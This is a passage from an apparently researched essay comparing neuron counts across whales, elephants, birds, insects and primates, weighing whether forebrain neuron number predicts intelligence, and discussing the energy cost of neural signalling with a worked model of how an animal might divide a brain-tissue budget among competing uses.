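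Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the earlier figures to undersampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg examined 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. The newer team calculates that the average counting frame contained less than one neuron. In the brain that team dissolved, the density of neurons in the grey matter varied almost fourfold from block to block, so an estimate based on a few tiny samples could easily be wrong.

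Small samples are only part of the explanation. They make an estimate less precise, but if the counting frames are placed at random, the estimate should be too low about as often as too high. A count of 200 neurons has a chance error of about 7%, and uneven tissue makes it larger. Yet the estimates for all ten pilot whales fell between 29 and 46 billion, far above 3.5 billion. If the true number is that low, something must have pushed every estimate up, such as a faulty measure of volume or a poor choice of sites, but nobody has shown what.

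Ridgway and colleagues measured neuron density at four sites in the killer whale's cortex and averaged its six layers as if they were equally thick. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that the outermost layer is thick and nearly empty, with 494 neurons per cubic millimetre compared with 37,165 in the layer below. They are right, but the error is too small to explain why the killer whale's count of cortical neurons is higher than ours. Even if the outermost layer took up half the thickness and the other five shared the rest equally, the average density would fall by only about 40%, and the killer whale would still have some 26 billion cortical neurons.

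Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also argue that their method must be sound because it agrees with stereology about cells other than neurons. They found 133 billion non-neuronal cells in the minke whale's cortex, including those of blood vessels, and Eriksen and Pakkenberg had estimated 98 billion glia, the cells that support neurons. But the 133 billion includes cells in the white matter. Mortensen and colleagues, from the same stereology group, counted only grey matter. If Eriksen and Pakkenberg did too, their estimate should be compared with the 47 billion non-neuronal cells that the newer team found in grey matter, and the methods disagree by at least a factor of two. Misidentified cells couldn't explain this, because the totals for all cells would also differ, at 111 billion for stereology and 50 billion for the newer method. Either the newer method lost nuclei or stereology overestimated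 the volume or density of the tissue, unless the animals themselves were very different.

The lower count is still more likely to be roughly right. The team predicted it, and for the elephant, whose cortex is even larger, the isotropic fractionator gave a count fairly close to Haug's estimate from slices. A much older study of fin whales, which counted through the full depth of the cortex, found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram. At that density, the minke whale's grey matter would have 7 to 8 billion neurons, more than twice the new count but half the human number.

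The count comes from half of one whale's brain. Individuals of the same species usually differ in neuron number by 20 to 50%, so an unusual animal is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. One brain is enough to make 12.8 billion implausible for the species if the method works on brains this large, but it can't show that the method does. Counting the same brain with both methods would be a much better test, and it may be possible because the team kept the left half for microscope work. An independent count would also help, since Herculano-Houzel helped develop both the method and the hypothesis that the result supports. She is also editor-in-chief of the journal that published it, though she took no part in its review.

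The minke whale count also cannot settle whether any whale has more cortical neurons than a human. Even the old estimate for the minke, 12.8 billion, was below the human 16 billion. The estimates above 16 billion come from toothed whales, the group that includes dolphins, pilot whales and killer whales. Their ancestors separated from those of baleen whales, such as the minke, about 30 million years ago. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues assume that the two groups follow the same pattern but say further counts must confirm it.

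The only toothed whale whose neurons anyone seems to have counted with the isotropic fractionator has far more cortical neurons than predicted. Darwinian Conservatism's blog post *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage"* (2026) reports that Avelino-de-Souza's 2018 doctoral thesis gave the short-finned pilot whale 11.8 billion, four times the prediction. Herculano-Houzel told the blogger by email that the brain had spent a very long time in preservative. Its nuclei glowed by themselves under the microscope, so the team couldn't be certain which ones belonged to neurons. This is a good reason to distrust the number, though it would be more convincing if the team had applied the same caution before seeing the result. She added that the laboratory now has a better-preserved brain from a beluga, another toothed whale.

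Pakkenberg's group does not appear to have replied to the new count. In its 2014 paper, the group had concluded that comparing neuron numbers across orders of animals has limited value, partly because birds have far fewer neurons than many mammals and still perform well on difficult tasks.

A whale's cortical neurons may also do less than a primate's. The minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter and less branched dendrites, the fibres that receive signals, than the giraffe's, even though the giraffe has a much smaller brain. All of the whale's cortical neurons also contain a protein involved in producing heat, compared with about 35% in hoofed mammals. Some researchers think whales evolved large brains partly to keep the brain warm in cold water, while others credit their complex social lives. If the heat explanation is right, a large part of the whale's brain serves a purpose that has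 little to do with thought.

### Are cerebellar neurons "motor" neurons?

Elephants have fewer cortical neurons than humans but three times as many neurons overall. Cortical neurons explain the human advantage only if there is a good reason to exclude the cerebellum. Before counting the elephant's neurons, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that the best guide to ability was the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. By that measure, elephants rank above humans, with 256 billion neurons to 85 billion. Her team then concluded that the count supported a link between ability and the cortex alone. Because they changed the hypothesis after seeing the data, it needs support from other evidence.

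Researchers have traditionally left out the cerebellum because it controls movement. Its cells don't connect to muscles but adjust commands from other parts of the brain, and many of them seem to do similar work for thought. *A Comparative Perspective* describes loops in which a region of cortex sends signals through the brainstem to the cerebellum and receives signals back through the thalamus. In capuchin monkeys, researchers traced separate loops for motor and non-motor regions. Brain scans of living people show pathways between the outer parts of the cerebellum and the association cortex, including the prefrontal region. The parts of the cerebellum in these loops have expanded substantially in great apes and humans.

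Damage to the cerebellum can change cognition as well as movement, which supports a role in thought that its connections alone don't prove. Other studies link it to working memory, decision making and understanding what other people are thinking. One proposal is that the cerebellum builds internal models, which predict the result of an action before it happens. A model of how the arm will move lets a person correct a reach early, and a model of how a line of reasoning will go might speed up thought in the same way. Practice could then make some mental steps automatic and free the cortex for others.

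Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues accept that the cerebellum takes part in cognition. They suggest that only the cerebellar neurons beyond the usual four per cortical neuron serve the senses and movement. In the elephant, about 227 billion cerebellar neurons would then handle jobs such as controlling the trunk, and 24 billion would work with the cortex, compared with nearly all of a human's 69 billion. However, the researchers infer what the cells do from a ratio, and nobody has identified a separate population of surplus neurons in the elephant.

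The number of neurons in the cerebellum is a poor measure of its importance, as people born without one show. In 2015 doctors in China described one such woman, then aged 24, in the journal *Brain*. She had not walked until she was seven or spoken intelligibly until she was six. As an adult she was unsteady and slurred her speech, but she could walk and talk. The cerebellum normally contains four-fifths of the brain's neurons, and the effects of lacking it were far milder than that fraction suggests. However, other regions had her whole childhood to compensate, so her case doesn't show that a normal cerebellum does little. It also doesn't support the view that the cerebellum is only for movement, since her speech was late and she could move without one.

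A better reason to discount cerebellar neurons is that nearly all of them are granule cells, which have an average of four short dendrites and only a handful of inputs. A human cortical neuron has about 9,000 synapses on average, if the cortex has 150 trillion in all. In a standard model of the cerebellum, each granule cell responds to a particular combination of a few signals, and the large Purkinje cells learn which combinations matter. This system needs huge numbers of simple cells, so counting each one as equal to a cortical neuron greatly exaggerates the cerebellum's capacity.

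Synapse counts allow a rough comparison between the elephant's cerebellum and the human cortex. The estimates for the human cerebellum in the first section imply 70 to 113 synapses per neuron. If the elephant's cerebellum has the same number per neuron, it has 17 to 28 trillion synapses. This is less than a fifth of the 150 trillion in the human cortex, or less than half if the lower published estimate of 60 trillion is right. So the elephant's extra 180 billion cerebellar neurons probably don't make up for its shortage of cortical ones, whether they serve movement or thought. But elephant cortical neurons are many times larger than human ones and may have more synapses each, in which case the difference between the two cortices is smaller than their neuron counts suggest.

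## How well does the number of forebrain neurons predict intelligence?

If cerebellar neurons contribute little to intelligence, the obvious measure to try is the number of neurons in the forebrain. Herculano-Houzel, in *Embodied (Embrained?) Cognitive Evolution, at Last!* (2018), argues that the absolute number of cortical neurons best predicts differences in cognitive ability between species. For birds, she uses the number of neurons in the pallium instead.

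She does not correct for body size. She thinks the correction adds noise and favours small-bodied animals, and that biologists adopted it mainly because they were annoyed to find that humans had neither the largest brain nor the largest cortex. She would also stop using brain size as a predictor.

Neurons may not be the right thing to count. The few measurements available suggest that a given volume of cortex contains about the same number of synapses in every species. If so, the elephant's cortex has more synapses than ours simply because it is larger. Herculano-Houzel argues in *In the Light of Evolution* that the number of synapses would then only reflect brain size, and couldn't explain why a chimpanzee and a cow, both with brains of about 400 g, behave so differently. The number of neurons might explain the difference, because primates fit more neurons into the same space.

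### A scaled-up primate brain

A rodent cortex with ten times as many neurons as another is about 50 times as large, because its neurons are also bigger. The same increase makes a primate cortex only about ten times as large, so the primate advantage in neuron number grows with brain size. A rodent brain enlarged to 1.5 kg would have about 12 billion neurons, a seventh of the human total.

Long fibres help to explain the difference. If neurons stayed as widely connected as the cortex expanded, their fibres would have to be longer, and the volume of the cortex should rise as the number of neurons to the power 4/3. A cortex with ten times as many neurons would then be about 22 times as large. Primates avoid much of this extra volume by keeping more connections local. When a primate cortex has ten times as many neurons, only about seven times as many send fibres into the white matter. Growth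 therefore changes the wiring of a primate cortex as well as its size. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, a review, explains that as brains grow, neurons in different regions move farther apart, which can make the regions work more independently.

Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain a "scaled-up primate brain", meaning that any primate with a brain this size should have about as many neurons as we do, at about the same densities and with the same ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons. Humans do have more cortical neurons for each neuron in the brainstem and deeper structures than most mammals, but *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that this ratio isn't the highest among primates. On these measures, humans stand out among primates only for their total number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2016) concludes in *The human advantage* that we reached that total by enlarging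 a densely packed kind of cortex that we share with other primates. But cell counts can't rule out differences in how human neurons connect or learn.

The hypothesis is hard to test on primates because their brain mass and neuron number rise together. The finding that larger-brained primates do better on cognitive tests therefore supports both measures equally. Separating the two requires animals whose neuron numbers don't follow from their brain size.

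Some carnivorans meet this requirement. A raccoon's brain weighs about the same as a cat's, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons* reports 438 million neurons in the raccoon's cortex and 250 million in the cat's. A lion's cortex weighs twice as much as a dog's but has almost the same number of neurons. The raccoon's count fits its reputation as a problem-solver. But the researcher Benson-Amram warned in Science News Explores that the link between neuron numbers and intelligence is unclear, and added that raccoons are very dexterous. Some of their extra neurons may be devoted to their paws.

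### Self-control in 36 species

In an unusually broad experimental comparison published in 2014, MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes both. In the A-not-B task, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched an experimenter move it somewhere else. The animal failed if it searched the old place. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the visible food and hit the wall.

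Absolute brain volume predicted success best, while the size of a species' social groups predicted it poorly. This supports the view that intelligence requires more brain, but the predictor was volume rather than neuron number, and most of the species were primates, in which the two are correlated.

The correlation with brain size came mainly from monkeys and apes. As *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* points out, MacLean and colleagues found no significant correlation among the other mammals. In the A-not-B task, monkeys and apes were the only group that reliably did better than the one-third success rate expected from picking at random among three cups. But the reanalysis had data on this task from only three bird species and one rodent, so it is weak evidence about birds or rodents.

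Elephants did badly despite their huge brains. In Nautilus' *The paradox of the elephant brain*, Herculano-Houzel suggests they may have too few neurons in the prefrontal cortex to solve such tasks. This fits her neuron counts, but the elephants could also have failed because the task didn't interest them.

Birds were a bigger problem for the idea that brain size predicts intelligence. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these three corvids (members of the crow family) matched great apes at holding back an unhelpful movement, despite having far smaller brains. According to the commentary *Bird brains*, the researchers thought neuron numbers might explain the result.

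But the cylinder task may be a poor test of intelligence. It only requires an animal to hold back one movement, which is much easier than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Parrots are good at waiting for the larger reward, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises the possibility that the cylinder task doesn't measure their ability. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports strong performance from a small songbird, whose brain must have far fewer neurons than an ape's. If the songbird and an ape both do well, we can't learn much from the task about what the ape's extra neurons add.

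### Small brains with many neurons

Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, used the isotropic fractionator to count neurons in 28 bird species. Parrots and songbirds (which include corvids) had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016), a macaw has more forebrain neurons than a macaque, even though the macaw's brain is the size of an unshelled walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon.

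Birds also distribute their neurons differently from mammals. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* used the same data to compare the pallium with the cerebellum. Parrots have 1.6 pallial neurons for every cerebellar one, songbirds about 1 and other birds 0.7. Mammals have 0.26 cortical neurons for every cerebellar one. So a parrot will usually have more forebrain neurons than a monkey with the same number of neurons in its whole brain.

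This result gives the hypothesis considerable support, because macaws and macaques have similar numbers of forebrain neurons despite their very different brain sizes. The hypothesis works less well for ravens and chimpanzees, the comparison that made bird intelligence famous.

*Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) summarises what corvids and parrots can do. Ravens will refuse a small reward for a tool they can use the next day to get a larger one. New Caledonian crows can plan a sequence of steps with several tools, keeping track of tools they can't see. One review compared corvids, parrots and primates in eight areas of cognition and another in 28, and both found similar levels of ability. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on a set of tests designed for primates, except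 on spatial tasks.

The next table ranks some of these species by forebrain neurons, along with the elephant and the minke whale.

| Animal | Brain mass | Forebrain neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | 7.4 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion |
| Northern minke whale | 2.7 kg | 3.2 billion |
| Kea (a parrot) | under 25 g | 1.28 billion |
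| Raven | under 25 g | 1.2 billion |
| Dog | 86 g | 0.53 billion |
| Raccoon | 34 g | 0.44 billion |
| Cat | 35 g | 0.25 billion |
| Brown bear | 315 g | 0.25 billion |

Ranking species by number of forebrain neurons puts humans first, while ranking them by brain mass does not. But a chimpanzee has six times as many forebrain neurons as a raven, while a human has only about twice as many as a chimpanzee. If ability depended on the ratio of neuron numbers, chimpanzees should be further ahead of ravens than humans are of chimpanzees. If it depended on the difference, humans should have the larger lead, because they have 8.6 billion more neurons than chimpanzees, which have 6.2 billion more than ravens. Either way, ravens should fall well short of chimpanzees, but the tests don't show this.

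The hypothesis can still be defended. The tests may be too easy to show what a chimpanzee's extra neurons do. Each bird neuron may also contribute more than a chimpanzee's, since *Bird brains* suggests that small, closely packed neurons can exchange signals faster.

Another defence, from Güntürkün and colleagues, is to count only associative neurons, those between the sensory and motor systems. Crows have twice as many of these as ostriches, although their brains are 2.5 times smaller. They also have roughly as many as a chimpanzee has in its prefrontal cortex. Güntürkün and colleagues admit that this last comparison isn't entirely fair, because chimpanzees also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex. Counting those would restore at least part of the gap between crows and chimpanzees. Narrowing the count also moves the hypothesis towards the allocation view. The count began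 with the whole brain, then left out the cerebellum, and now leaves out the sensory and motor parts of the forebrain.

They don't think the number of neurons is enough in any case. They list three other features that intelligent birds and mammals evolved separately: a region that works like the prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine (a chemical signal involved in learning and motivation) to the association areas, and a flexible way for groups of neurons to hold information in working memory. All three concern how the brain is organised. The list doesn't include a layered cortex, since birds can be intelligent without one.

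Research on pigeons suggests a more modest role for neuron number. *Apes feathered apes and pigeons* (2017) reviewed five areas of cognition in which researchers had tested pigeons, corvids and primates with similar methods, and found their abilities much more alike than their neuron counts would suggest. Pigeons can learn to tell correctly spelled four-letter English words from misspelled ones. But they learn more slowly than corvids, need more examples to grasp an abstract rule, and have trouble applying it to new material. Neuron number may therefore have more effect on how quickly an animal learns and how broadly it applies what it has learned than on whether it can solve a particular problem.

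### Innovation in wild birds

The most careful test so far, from 2022, looked only at birds. It combined neuron counts for 111 species with a database of more than 4,400 reports of feeding innovations in the wild. Caspar and colleagues know of no other study that both used measured neuron counts and allowed statistically for the species' shared ancestry. Without that correction, a dozen clever crow species would count as a dozen independent pieces of evidence, even though they may all have inherited their abilities from one ancestor.

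Bird species with more neurons innovated more. The number of neurons in the pallium predicted innovation best, followed by the number in the cerebellum and then the brainstem. Birds with more neurons than expected for their body mass were also more innovative, so both absolute and relative numbers mattered. Packing neurons more tightly did not help in itself, because innovative birds tended to have larger brains with a lower density of neurons.

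The team's explanation is that larger parrots and corvids have many more pallial neurons than smaller ones, while in most other birds the number rises more slowly with body size. Because the pallium makes up much of the brain, these additional neurons make the brain large both in absolute terms and relative to body size. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* reports that absolute brain size doesn't predict innovation in birds, because ostriches, emus, bustards and turkeys have fairly large brains and rarely innovate. The team's explanation accounts for this result too. Neuron number predicts innovation better than absolute brain size, as Herculano-Houzel would expect. But a measure corrected for body size also predicts it, which is evidence against her claim that the correction only adds noise.

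The study's weakness is its tally of innovations, a measure whose problems Logan and colleagues had already described. A species may have a low total because few people have watched it or because its habitat gives it little reason to try new foods. *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* reports that birds from the group that includes ostriches and emus can solve a new feeding task when given one. Even if the tally is sound, the result applies only to feeding in birds, and whether it holds for other animals or abilities is still unknown.

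### Two birds and two monkeys

Another way to test the hypothesis is to compare different kinds of brain with similar numbers of neurons. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) describes a survey that tried this. It paired the squirrel monkey (3.2 billion neurons in the whole brain) with the blue-and-yellow macaw (3.1 billion), and the owl monkey (1.5 billion) with the grey parrot (1.6 billion). Eighty-three people read descriptions of how these animals behave in the wild, with clues to their identity removed where possible, and rated how complex the behaviour was.

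Overall, the raters placed the two animals with more neurons above the two with fewer, and they ranked neither birds nor monkeys consistently higher. The apparent support for neuron number depends almost entirely on tool use. In the main survey, tool use was the only category in which the squirrel monkey scored significantly higher than the owl monkey, or the macaw than the grey parrot. Both animals with fewer neurons scored slightly higher than their counterparts for shelter and navigation, although these differences could easily be due to chance.

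The evidence was also weakest for tool use. The survey found no reports of it in wild owl monkeys or grey parrots and treated it as absent. But grey parrots do use tools in captivity, and few people have studied either species in the wild. The survey also acknowledges that its raters were mostly online workers with no training in animal behaviour, that nobody had checked the method against animals of known ability, and that four groups of species are too few to support a general rule.

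The survey matched the animals on total neurons, whereas Herculano-Houzel's current hypothesis is about forebrain neurons. Parrots have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain than monkeys do, so each bird probably had more forebrain neurons than the monkey it was paired with. If the number of forebrain neurons determines ability, the birds should have done better. They didn't, but the survey was so noisy that this is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

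### Why the link weakens across distant groups

The correlation between forebrain neuron number and ability gets weaker as researchers include more distantly related animals. If neuron number determined ability by the same rule in every group, adding groups should make the relationship clearer, because it widens the range of neuron numbers. But two groups can have very different abilities at the same neuron number, or similar abilities at very different numbers.

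One possible reason is that the effect of extra neurons depends on where they go. In computer models of neural networks, adding a layer of processing can have different effects from adding a parallel pathway or changing the pattern of connections. If evolution enlarged the brains of parrots and monkeys in different ways, an extra billion neurons might not have given both the same abilities. Neuron number would then predict intelligence better among close relatives, whose brains share a basic plan.

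Fish and reptiles also complicate the link between neuron count and intelligence. Reptiles typically have smaller brains and far fewer neurons than birds, yet Caspar and colleagues cite evidence that reptiles perform as well as some birds and mammals in several areas of cognition. They also cite recent work in which small-brained fish showed various abilities comparable to those of primates. According to EarthSky (2016), Herculano-Houzel herself acknowledged that the link was not yet firmly established.

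### How clever was *Tyrannosaurus*?

A dispute over dinosaurs has tested how much anyone can infer from a neuron count alone. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated the forebrain sizes of extinct dinosaurs from the shape of their braincases and converted these into neuron counts. She proposed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* and similar large predators shared key mental abilities with monkeys and apes. Caspar and colleagues rejected this in 2024. Jensen and colleagues criticised their reply in 2025, and Caspar and colleagues answered that December.

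To infer an extinct animal's abilities from its skull, a researcher has to know how much of the braincase the brain filled, how densely it was packed with neurons, and what an animal with that many neurons can do. The first two are already very uncertain. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* compared 251 living species and found that birds and mammals have larger brains for their body size than reptiles, with neurons packed much more densely. Nobody knows where *Tyrannosaurus* fell between a typical reptile and a typical bird. If its brain filled anywhere from half to all of the braincase, and its neuron density could have varied by a factor of ten, the highest estimate of its neuron count would be 20 times the lowest.

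Jensen and colleagues agree with Caspar and colleagues that the estimates are too unreliable to show how clever these dinosaurs were, but the two groups disagree about living animals. Jensen and colleagues regard the number of forebrain neurons as the best brain-based guide to ability in birds and mammals, and cite 16 articles in support. Caspar and colleagues reply that none of the 16 considered neuron counts directly and most emphasised relative measures of the brain. They accept that neuron number matters, but as one factor among many.

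They also argue that a high count wouldn't need a cognitive explanation. Neuron numbers rise with body mass in living birds and mammals, so a very large dinosaur might have had many neurons whatever its abilities. They find it implausible that adding unspecified forebrain neurons is enough to produce new abilities. The minke whale has more than twice as many forebrain neurons as a raven, but nobody would conclude from this that it can plan for the next day. Likewise, we couldn't conclude from even an exact count that *Tyrannosaurus* thought like a monkey.

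### What a million neurons can do

A honeybee's whole brain has about a million neurons, roughly a thousandth of the number in a raven's pallium. *Are bigger brains better?* points out that insects nevertheless have many kinds of movement and complex societies, and that some can distinguish small numbers, direct their attention and sort objects into something like categories.

Some of what bees learn is fairly abstract. In 2001 Giurfa and colleagues showed honeybees a colour at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and rewarded them for choosing the arm marked with the same colour. The bees then matched striped patterns they had never been trained on, so they had learned something more general than which colour to visit. Other bees learned to choose the arm that didn't match. In 2017 Loukola and colleagues taught bumblebees to roll a ball to a target for sugar water. Bees that had watched another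 bee move the furthest of three balls usually moved the nearest one instead when they could, which was easier.

Models help to explain how so few neurons can be enough. In one, Vasas and Chittka simulated a bee that flies close to a pattern and inspects its shapes one at a time. The brightness changes as the bee passes over each shape, so the network only has to count the changes. Four artificial neurons were enough to estimate the number of shapes, because the bee's movement turns a hard visual problem into a simple sequence. A real bee uses many more neurons to count, since it also has to see, fly and steer along the pattern. But the final step needs few neurons, and *Are bigger brains better?* reports that network models of attention and categorisation also need very few.

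These results show that an ability that looks advanced in a monkey may need only a small circuit, so passing a single test of it is poor evidence that another species has a large general capacity. They support the organisation view to that extent, because a well-arranged circuit with few neurons can do what a poorly arranged one with many could not. They also make it less surprising that ravens can match chimpanzees on particular tasks.

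The number of neurons may still matter. A circuit that counts shapes can't also remember where a rival hid food, and an animal that does thousands of different things needs either many circuits or a flexible one it can reuse. The extra storage of a larger brain would help, though *Are bigger brains better?* suggests that new kinds of behaviour may depend more on how the parts of a brain connect. Nobody seems to have shown that a bee can save a tool for the next day, or do well across anything like the 28 areas of cognition in which corvids and parrots rival primates. Most insect experiments train animals on one problem at a time, usually with a sugar reward. It is therefore unclear how general a bee's intelligence is, and how much of any shortfall comes from having so few neurons.

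## What makes brain tissue scarce, and how do its uses compete?

Even if more neurons would let a bee or a raven solve more problems, natural selection limits their number, mainly because neurons use a lot of energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's resting energy in adults and as much as half in early childhood, according to *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025). For most animals the figure is between 2 and 10%, according to *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003). A brain also takes up room, and the further apart its parts are, the harder it is for them to exchange signals.

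### The price of a signal

Neurons use most of their signalling energy to pump ions, or charged atoms, across their outer membranes. A neuron maintains a voltage across this membrane by pumping sodium ions out. When it fires an electrical pulse, or spike, sodium rushes back in along its fibre, and the signal then lets more sodium into the neurons that receive it. The cells pump this sodium out again using ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells.

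Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up this energy use for rodents. They attributed 47% of the signalling energy to spikes travelling along fibres, 34% to the receiving side of synapses and 13% to maintaining the resting voltage. But they assumed that a spike lets in four times as much sodium as it needs, a number taken from the squid's giant nerve fibre. Neurons in the mammalian cortex let in only about 1.24 times the minimum. With this correction, Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, cut the share for spikes in the cortex to 21% and raised the share for the receiving side of synapses to 50%.

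Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated how many spikes the human cortex has the energy to produce. Because human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses than a rat's, he estimated that each spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. He subtracted the energy used for general upkeep and resting voltages from the total the cortex gets from glucose, which left about 13% for spikes. That is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or about one every six seconds. A neuron that responds strongly fires about 50 spikes a second, so the cortex has enough energy for only 1 neuron in 312 to be strongly active at once, even if all the others stay silent.

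The figure of 1 in 312 is rough, because the 13% is the small amount left after subtracting large and uncertain energy uses. When Lennie chose extreme values that all lowered the energy used per spike, the average rate rose to 0.94 spikes a second, which would allow about 1 neuron in 53. Applying the correction of Howarth and colleagues to his original figures gives about 1 in 225. On any of these estimates, only a small fraction of the cortex can be highly active at once.

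The silent neurons still add to what a group can represent. A group of 100 neurons with one active at a time can represent 100 different things, but with three active it can represent 161,700, the number of ways to choose three from 100. Researchers call this kind of code sparse, and it conveys a lot of information with few spikes. Laughlin and Sejnowski cite estimates that the most efficient fraction of active neurons is between 1 and 16%.

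### Thinking hard costs little extra

The brain uses a lot of energy even at rest, and a difficult task adds little to that. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that goal-directed thought raises the brain's energy use by about 5%. They also estimate that the brain runs on roughly 17 watts, so an hour of concentration would use less than one extra kilocalorie, a fraction of the energy in a single peanut.

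Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025), in *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, reviewed measurements of energy use in the brain and the whole body. A task can raise energy use in one brain region by as much as half, but studies of the whole brain have found increases of between zero and about 10%. Sitting and reading uses about as much energy as just sitting. When researchers measured professional chess players during a match, their energy use was not significantly higher than at rest, contrary to the popular belief that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day in tournaments. Learning a new skill may use more energy than practising a familiar one, perhaps because learning changes connections between neurons.

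Blazey, Lee and colleagues found similar numbers in *Task-evoked deactivations* (May 2026), a scanning study of 22 adults with an average age of 73. They measured glucose use during rest, button-pressing and word completion, each on a separate day. Use across the whole brain rose by an average of 2.6% in the button task and 8.0% in the harder word task, but both estimates were compatible with no change.

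In the same study, Blazey and colleagues found that glucose use during a demanding task mostly rose in the default mode network, a set of brain regions that is most active at rest. They couldn't rule out small decreases in some of these regions. The finding complicates a common explanation for why total energy use hardly changes. Blood-oxygen signals in the network fall during demanding tasks, and many researchers have assumed that its regions then use less energy, which offsets the increase elsewhere.

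Concentrating uses little extra energy, so running low on fuel is unlikely to be why hard thinking feels tiring. One popular theory is that the feeling of effort signals an opportunity cost, the value of the other things the same mental machinery could be doing. *When do we experience effort?* rejects that theory, and the question remains open. For the size and allocation views, the important energy use is the upkeep of brain tissue, which continues whether or not an animal is thinking.

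### The best way to divide a budget

Suppose an animal can support a fixed amount of brain and has several uses for it. Let *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ be the amounts of tissue given to each use, *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ the resources needed per unit of tissue for each use, and *B* the total resources available, so that *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*x*ₙ = *B*. The benefit to the animal is some function *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), and the problem is to maximize *F* without exceeding *B*.

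Take a small part of the budget, *ε*, away from use *j* and spend it on use *i*. It buys *ε*/*c*ᵢ more tissue for *i* and removes *ε*/*c*ⱼ from *j*. Writing *F*ᵢ for the marginal benefit of *i* (the extra benefit from one more unit), the total benefit changes by *ε* × (*F*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ − *F*ⱼ/*c*ⱼ). If the bracket is positive, the transfer helps. If it is negative, the opposite transfer helps. At the best division neither can help, so the bracket must be zero for every pair of uses that receive tissue:

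*F*₁/*c*₁ = *F*₂/*c*₂ = … = *F*ₙ/*c*ₙ = *λ*

The number *λ* is the benefit of one more unit of budget. A use should get nothing if its first unit of tissue would return less than *λ* per unit of budget. The rule gives the best division when each extra unit of tissue helps less than the one before. Economists use it to divide spending, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) applies related reasoning about returns on investment to AI.

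Noise in ion channels is a physical reason to expect diminishing returns in neurons. These channels, which let ions through a membrane, open and close partly at random, and a neuron's signal-to-noise ratio rises only as the square root of the number of channels. As Laughlin and Sejnowski point out, doubling the ratio takes four times as many channels and four times the energy. A whole ability need not follow the same law, but the square root is a convenient example of diminishing returns.

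A hypothetical animal has 90 units of brain tissue to divide among vision, motor control and planning, and each unit needs the same resources. Its total benefit is *F* = 2√*x*(vision) + 2√*x*(motor) + √*x*(planning), where *x* is the tissue given to each use. The marginal benefit of each use is its weight divided by 2√*x*. Total benefit is greatest when these marginal benefits are equal, which happens when tissue is proportional to the square of the weight. With weights of 2, 2 and 1, vision and motor control get 40 units each and planning gets 10. The animal then moves somewhere dark, and the weight on vision falls to 1 and eventually to 0.

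| | Vision | Motor control | Planning | Planning ability (√*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 40 | 40 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Vision worth half as much | 15 | 60 | 15 | 3.87 (up 22%) |
| Vision worth nothing | 0 | 72 | 18 | 4.24 (up 34%) |

Losing vision frees 40 units, but planning gets only 8 of them. The other 32 go to motor control, which is worth more to this animal. Planning ability therefore rises by 34%, whereas it would rise by 124% if planning got all 40. Still, if vision kept its original value, the whole budget would have to grow by 80% for planning to reach the same 18 units, although a brain that much larger would also see and move better.

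The result changes considerably if some tissue uses more energy than other tissue. Jamadar and colleagues report that signalling in the association regions that expanded in human evolution uses up to 67% more energy than signalling in sensory and motor regions, so the tissue most useful for thought may also be among the most energy-intensive. If planning tissue in the example used 67% more energy per unit, the original animal should have fewer than 4 units of it instead of 10.

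### What the rule leaves out

In the calculation, tissue can move freely between uses, but real tissue can't always change its function. An area wired to receive signals from the eyes can't simply start controlling a paw, though the visual cortex of blind people does take on some other functions. Evolution can change the wiring, but only if the necessary genetic variation arises.

If one circuit serves both vision and planning, its tissue also can't be divided into separate amounts for each. The circuit's value is the sum of what it adds to both uses, so when vision becomes less useful, selection may shrink the circuit and make planning worse. Even if the circuits are separate, sight supplies much of the information an animal plans with, so an animal that can see only a short distance may have less use for a long plan.

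The most serious omission is that natural selection favours reproduction rather than intelligence. An animal that saves energy on vision can put it into growth, fat or eggs. The budget *B* is therefore not really fixed, and planning competes for energy with the rest of the body as well as with other uses of the brain.

### Brains and guts

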